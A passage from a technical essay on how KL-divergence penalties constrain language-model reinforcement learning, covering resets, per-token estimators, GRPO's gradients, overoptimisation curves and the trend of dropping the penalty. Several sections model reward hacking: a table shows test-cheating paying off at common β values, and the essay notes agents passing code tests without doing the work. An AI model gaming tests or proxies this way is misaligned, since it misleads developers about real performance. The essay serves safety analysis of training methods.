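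Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why resets help in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They construct a problem in which the starting model finds a best answer in at least about one in six attempts. Ordinary training can still make best answers extremely rare, even as the average reward rises because other answers improve. Training then stalls for a very long time because it has almost no best answers to learn from. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty takes effect only after best answers have become rare. With resets, developers can use a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each change small and preserves the best answers, and the rounds together still reach the optimum.

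Huang and colleagues prove this result and present it as a success, which it is if the reward is what the developers want. But if the reward is a flawed proxy, the theorem means that a strong penalty with resets eventually gives no protection against fully optimising that proxy. Their analysis assumes a bounded reward. It also treats each answer as a single choice, so it doesn't cover agents that act over many steps.

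Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues are evidence that resets don't always make models exploit their reward. They trained four small models to summarise online posts using a learned reward model, then had a stronger reward model compare the results with reference summaries. Switching from a fixed reference to resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78%, 69% to 76% and 54% to 70% for three of the models, and lowered it from 83% to 82% for the fourth. In a separate test on general instructions, which another language model judged, resets did slightly better at one of three model sizes and slightly or clearly worse at the other two.

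By the equivalence above, a smaller β should have achieved the same as resets, but no fixed β did in the summarisation task. Training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, and the path it takes evidently affects the result. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training between resets leads to policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, and that the reward model is more accurate for such policies. They also used a much stronger penalty with resets, trying β values between 0.2 and 0.4 for a summarisation model with a billion parameters, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference. These were short runs with small models, so the results are weak evidence about what happens after dozens of resets.

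### Keeping the original as an anchor

A limit on total divergence has a clear meaning when the reference is fixed. If developers have tested the original policy thoroughly, they know roughly which events are rare under it and can work out how likely a budget of 20 nats could make them. After a reset, they need to run new tests, on a policy that has just learned to pursue the reward, before they can make the same calculation. A fixed reference also helps keep a learned reward model accurate. As Ackermann and colleagues explain, developers usually train such a model on the initial policy's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

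Penalising departures from the original policy also limits how much the agent learns. The penalty is the same for a useful new skill and a new way to exploit the reward if both are equally improbable under the original policy. The more the agent has to learn, the weaker the penalty must be, until it prevents very little.

Developers could avoid part of this trade-off by using two references, a recent one to keep training stable and the original one to measure the total departure. In the example with resets every 100 steps, a separate budget of 50 nats for departure from the original default would run out after about 620 steps, when the agent had moved the quantity a little over 220 units. The developers could then test the new behaviour before deciding whether to make it the default.

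## What KL penalties do in the training of language models

Even when developers keep the original model as a fixed anchor, the effect of a KL penalty depends on how they compute it and how large they make it. The earlier formulas assume that an agent loses β units of reward for each nat of total departure from the original model. Training software often applies a slightly different penalty, and many recent training methods have none.

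### Computing the penalty token by token

Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between two language models over all possible texts, because there are too many texts. Training software estimates it from the texts that the model actually writes. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. By the chain rule, the sum of these logarithms over a text, averaged over many texts, is the total divergence. The task score usually arrives only at the last token, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) sets out, and is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The net score of a text $y$ is then

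$$R(y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t|y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|y_{<t})},$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$.

Suppose a model departs by an average of 0.005 nats per token and β = 0.05. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.25 of its reward of 1. An answer of 10,000 tokens loses 2.5, more than the entire reward, so the model would have to depart less at each token or write less.

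If developers divide the penalty by the number of tokens, L, but leave the reward unchanged, both answers lose only 0.00025, because the deduction for each nat falls from β to β/L. With rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier proof shows that the total departure is at most 20 nats when the penalty applies to the sum. When it applies to the average over 1,000 tokens, the limit is 20,000 nats, and it rises with the length of the text.

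GRPO, as introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), still weighs the reward against a penalty of β per nat of the answer's total KL divergence. It looks like a case of this because the penalty is inside an average over the answer's tokens, but the same average also shrinks the reward's effect on training. *A Comedy of Estimators* writes the objective with the penalty outside the average. Taken literally, that version shrinks only the reward's effect, so for a 1,000-token answer each nat counts a thousand times as much relative to the reward.

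GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts at the same question. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division increases the difference in reward between success and failure from 1 to about 3. Relative to the reward, the penalty per nat of KL divergence is then a third of what β suggests.

### When the gradient doesn't match the penalty

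Training changes a model's parameters by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the objective fastest. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that software can estimate the size of the KL divergence correctly and still follow the wrong gradient. The gradient is right on average if developers subtract the simple log ratio from the reward. But if they add it to the loss, the function that training minimises directly, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds random noise without restraining the model.

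GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss, which does restrain the model. However, the estimate's gradient leaves out how an early token affects the departures that follow. The gradient at each token also differs from that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because averaging the paper's formula over the tokens the model might choose gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite order.

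The opposite order uses the default probabilities as weights, so it gives almost no weight to an action that the default almost never takes. Suppose an agent takes a one-in-a-million action half the time. The divergence is 6.2 nats in the intended order and 0.69 nats in the opposite one. If that action is worth 1 unit, all others are worth 0 and β = 0.2, the best policy takes the action once in about 6,700 tries under the intended penalty and 80% of the time under the opposite one. This example covers only a single choice, and the agent would still have to find the action during training, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the earlier limits to a model just because its developers report a KL penalty.

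*A Comedy of Estimators* compared these versions by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. The version with the correct gradient gave stable training and better models, both on mathematics and on other tasks. GRPO's version was also stable. Using the simple log ratio in the loss made training unstable, and using GRPO's estimate in the reward made it collapse. According to the paper, widely used software libraries contain incorrect versions.

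### Where the departures occur

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a worst-case bound of Lδ nats on the KL divergence over a turn of L tokens when each token is capped at δ nats. A model reaches this bound only if it diverges by the full δ nats at every token.

Trained models don't seem to behave like that. *Sparse but Critical* compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, using problems from a mathematics competition. One version was trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which constrains training more tightly. The trained model's probabilities were almost the same as the original's at more than 83% of token positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Departures were larger on average near the start of an answer and rose slightly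 again near the end.

These few positions strongly affect performance. When the researchers let the original model write and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, it gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's text brought performance back down. The average divergence per token can therefore be misleading. If a model departs by 1 nat at each of ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer and nowhere else, the average is 0.01 nats per token, yet those ten tokens may decide the answer.

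The study measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats at any token, so it doesn't show how large the KL divergence was at the rare large departures. It also gives little reason to think the KL penalty caused the sparse pattern, since DAPO produced the same pattern without one. Training the same model to imitate example answers led to much more widespread changes.

*RL's Razor* (2026) offers the explanation that, among the many ways of solving a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find those closest in KL to the original model. This is reassuring if the closest solution is the intended one, but it may not be. Suppose the original model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 attempts, games the test once in 100, and otherwise fails. The closest policy that always gets the reward keeps the same ratio of honest to gamed solutions, so it games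 the test 99% of the time, yet its KL divergence from the original model is only 4.6 nats.

Two theoretical papers argue that the KL penalty itself pushes departures into particular places. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reasons that changing a final answer incurs a penalty at fewer tokens than changing the reasoning. But the total also depends on the size of the penalty at each token. Suppose the default model reaches answer A in 10% of attempts, but writes A only once in 10,000 times after reasoning towards a different answer. Forcing it to write A regardless of its reasoning takes about 8.3 nats of KL divergence, while steering the reasoning towards A takes about 2.3. The paper's argument therefore holds only if the reasoning leaves the answer fairly open.

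When the paper's model was trained with majority-vote rewards, accuracy dropped and the number of different final answers per batch fell sharply, until the model gave the same answer to unrelated questions. Blocking updates from the answer tokens prevented this collapse. The result fits the claim that training changed answers directly, but the researchers didn't measure how the nats were divided between answer and reasoning. The paper also gives another explanation, that some parameters affect the answers to all questions, so reinforcing a popular answer to one question makes it more likely for other questions too.

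Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, separate writing a solution from deciding whether to accept it or try again. A model that makes three attempts of 300 tokens each has 900 KL penalty terms for writing and three for decisions. They conclude that the penalty constrains the writing heavily but the decisions relatively little. In arithmetic experiments, they found that models trained by reinforcement learning generalised better mainly because their decisions had improved.

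Here too, the number of terms in the KL sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because raising the probability of stopping from 10% to 90% adds 1.76 nats whether the model has written three tokens or 900. There is still an asymmetry, since a single decision can change all the text that follows, while a change of style has to be repeated at many tokens. The experiments are also consistent with the reward alone having improved the decisions.

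### Natural sentences and long-term plans

A similar distinction underlies the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, which starts from a thought experiment about a device that makes a requested outcome happen by any means. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, the device blows the building up. The author thinks that game-playing AI of the 2010s often found such solutions and that language models rarely do, and wonders whether training methods are the reason. From the early 2000s on, these methods increasingly limited how much each update could change the probabilities of actions. A model trained this way should be unlikely to blow up the building unless similar strategies have already worked for it.

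By the chain rule, the KL term counts a departure in plans exactly as it counts one in wording. The reply mentioned earlier, that the term acts mostly from sentence to sentence and lets through a well-written argument for cheating, is therefore wrong as a description of the formula. The two kinds of departure differ in how many nats they require. The table gives the penalty for three behaviours at β = 0.005, which *Don't Peek at the Answer* used, and at β = 0.05, a current setting in the open-instruct training software. Passing the task earns a reward of 1.

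| Behaviour | Total KL | Penalty at β = 0.005 | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writing the same 200 tokens of gibberish, each 1 in 22,000 by default | 2,000 nats | 10 | 100 |
| Always cheating, 1 in a million by default | 13.8 nats | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Always cheating, 1 in 100 by default | 4.6 nats | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A reward of 1 is too small to make the gibberish worthwhile, but a model that can't pass honestly gains by cheating in all four other cases. So the reply is right about the effect at these penalties. To keep the more common kind of cheating below half of all attempts, developers would need a β above 0.22. That β would also hold back any honest skill that is equally rare. Cohen and colleagues had this problem when they tried a constant penalty in their teacher experiment.

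The author's hope about small updates has a different problem, because limiting each update doesn't limit the total change. According to the discussion, a lower propensity for extreme solutions is still not zero.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

The best-known measurements of reward against KL divergence come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Because human judgements of quality are expensive to collect, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of many answers.

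As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the stand-in for true quality rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, simple curves fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\ln d).$$

The constants depend on the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. If the curves still hold at large enough KL divergences, quality returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

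A total budget set at the peak would have worked well in this experiment if developers had known where the peak was. The KL penalty was less useful because it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving true quality, so it offered little beyond what stopping training early would have achieved. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so KL values can't be compared directly between the two methods.

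Later work by Kwa and colleagues and by Gui and colleagues, described earlier, linked the fall in quality to the kind of errors a reward model makes. The larger change is that developers of reasoning models often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimisation.

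A program that compares a number with the known solution leaves an agent little to exploit, but one that runs tests on the agent's code leaves more, because the agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing the work.

### From a target to no penalty

The first researchers to train language models on human preferences chose a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. As Lambert describes it, each update changed β by at most 2%, so β could double in about 35 updates. The controller worked almost like a limit on the total divergence for each text, since larger rewards would have led to a higher β instead of a larger divergence. Developers later went back to a small fixed β, which doesn't provide this limit.

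Many developers have since dropped the penalty. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models trained with β = 0 in 2025. DAPO removed the term so that the model could explore more freely in long chains of reasoning. GLM-5, a 2026 model, was trained without it to speed up improvement, and the report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention KL in its training objective. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, kept the term, as did NVIDIA's long training run with its very small β and repeated resets.

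Papers on training agents also differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which tries to stop agents from using tools needlessly, includes a KL term in its objective. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, with a KL term for the whole trajectory, but sets that term's coefficient to zero, citing other recent work that does the same. These examples come from developers who publish their methods and are too few to show what share of all training still uses a penalty. But they make it unsafe to assume that a new agent was trained with one.

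The usual justification for omitting the KL penalty is that training on checked answers needs no protection against errors in a reward model. Lambert largely agrees, adding that in his team's earlier work, models learned mathematics without getting worse at other things. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

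TMax's instabilities were absent in runs of fewer than five turns and increased beyond ten. Lambert attributes such problems mainly to a mismatch between two copies of the model. One copy generates the transcripts while training updates the other, and in long runs the first falls behind. The copies may also run on different software that calculates slightly different probabilities. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the copies. Lambert sees this as the current focus of work on keeping training under control. Ignoring these tokens stabilises training but doesn't limit how far the model ends up from the original, because both copies change together.

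With β = 0, the earlier bound on total departure, the gain in reward divided by β, becomes infinite. Actual departures are still finite. In one training run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated over about a million attempts, which Lambert calls a healthy pattern. That run trained the model to answer questions, not to act as an agent over many turns.

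### Restraint in training and restraint in action

The KL penalty exists only during training. The software compares the language model with its reference and changes the parameters, then usually discards the reference when training ends. After that, no penalty applies when the finished model departs from its former default, however often it does so. A person resisting a habit, by contrast, has to make the effort each time, and can stop if the reason for it disappears.

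This makes no difference to an ideally trained model in the situations it trained on. As *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* explains, the best policy's probabilities already combine each action's long-term value with its default probability, and β sets their relative weight. The model therefore acts as if it were still weighing reward against departure from the default.

Outside those situations, the balance may not hold. The paper describes a model with 2 billion parameters that was trained to operate web pages, with a penalty on departures from the original model. After training, the order in which the model saw the page's fields was reversed. The task, the rewards, the default policy and the best action in every situation stayed the same, yet the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Its score after the KL penalty fell from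 0.42 to slightly below zero. An agent that weighed reward against departure while acting could in principle have found the right balance again. The trained model could use only what it had learned, which produced different preferences when the page looked different.

The same gap affects long horizons. If training runs last 50 turns, the penalty covers 50 turns of departure. Developers may then let the agent work for 5,000 turns, and nothing adds up the departure in nats over that time. The agent also keeps its learned departures after the reward for them ends, much like the simulated agent of Moskovitz and colleagues, whose default had absorbed a rewarded action. In this respect, a trained model is more like a person whose effort has become habit than one still making it.

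Developers can also apply a restraint while an agent is acting. The hard limit that Cohen and colleagues built into their agent's network worked this way, and so does a quantilizer that selects among its default's options each time it acts. Both require the default model to run alongside the agent or in its place, which takes extra computation. Developers also have to decide when to reset the count of nats.

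Measuring the total over a long run would be simpler than limiting it. Developers could save the agent's transcript, calculate the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's for each token the agent wrote, and add up the results. Averaged over many runs, this sum estimates the total KL divergence. None of the studies described here reports this figure for an agent over thousands of steps. *Sparse but Critical* measured single answers with a different divergence, and *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* measured how far agents were from the best policy instead of from their default. It therefore remains unclear whether the total keeps growing in proportion to the length of a run, as in the steady-push examples, or comes mostly from a few early decisions, as it did when the simulated teacher learned to say nothing.
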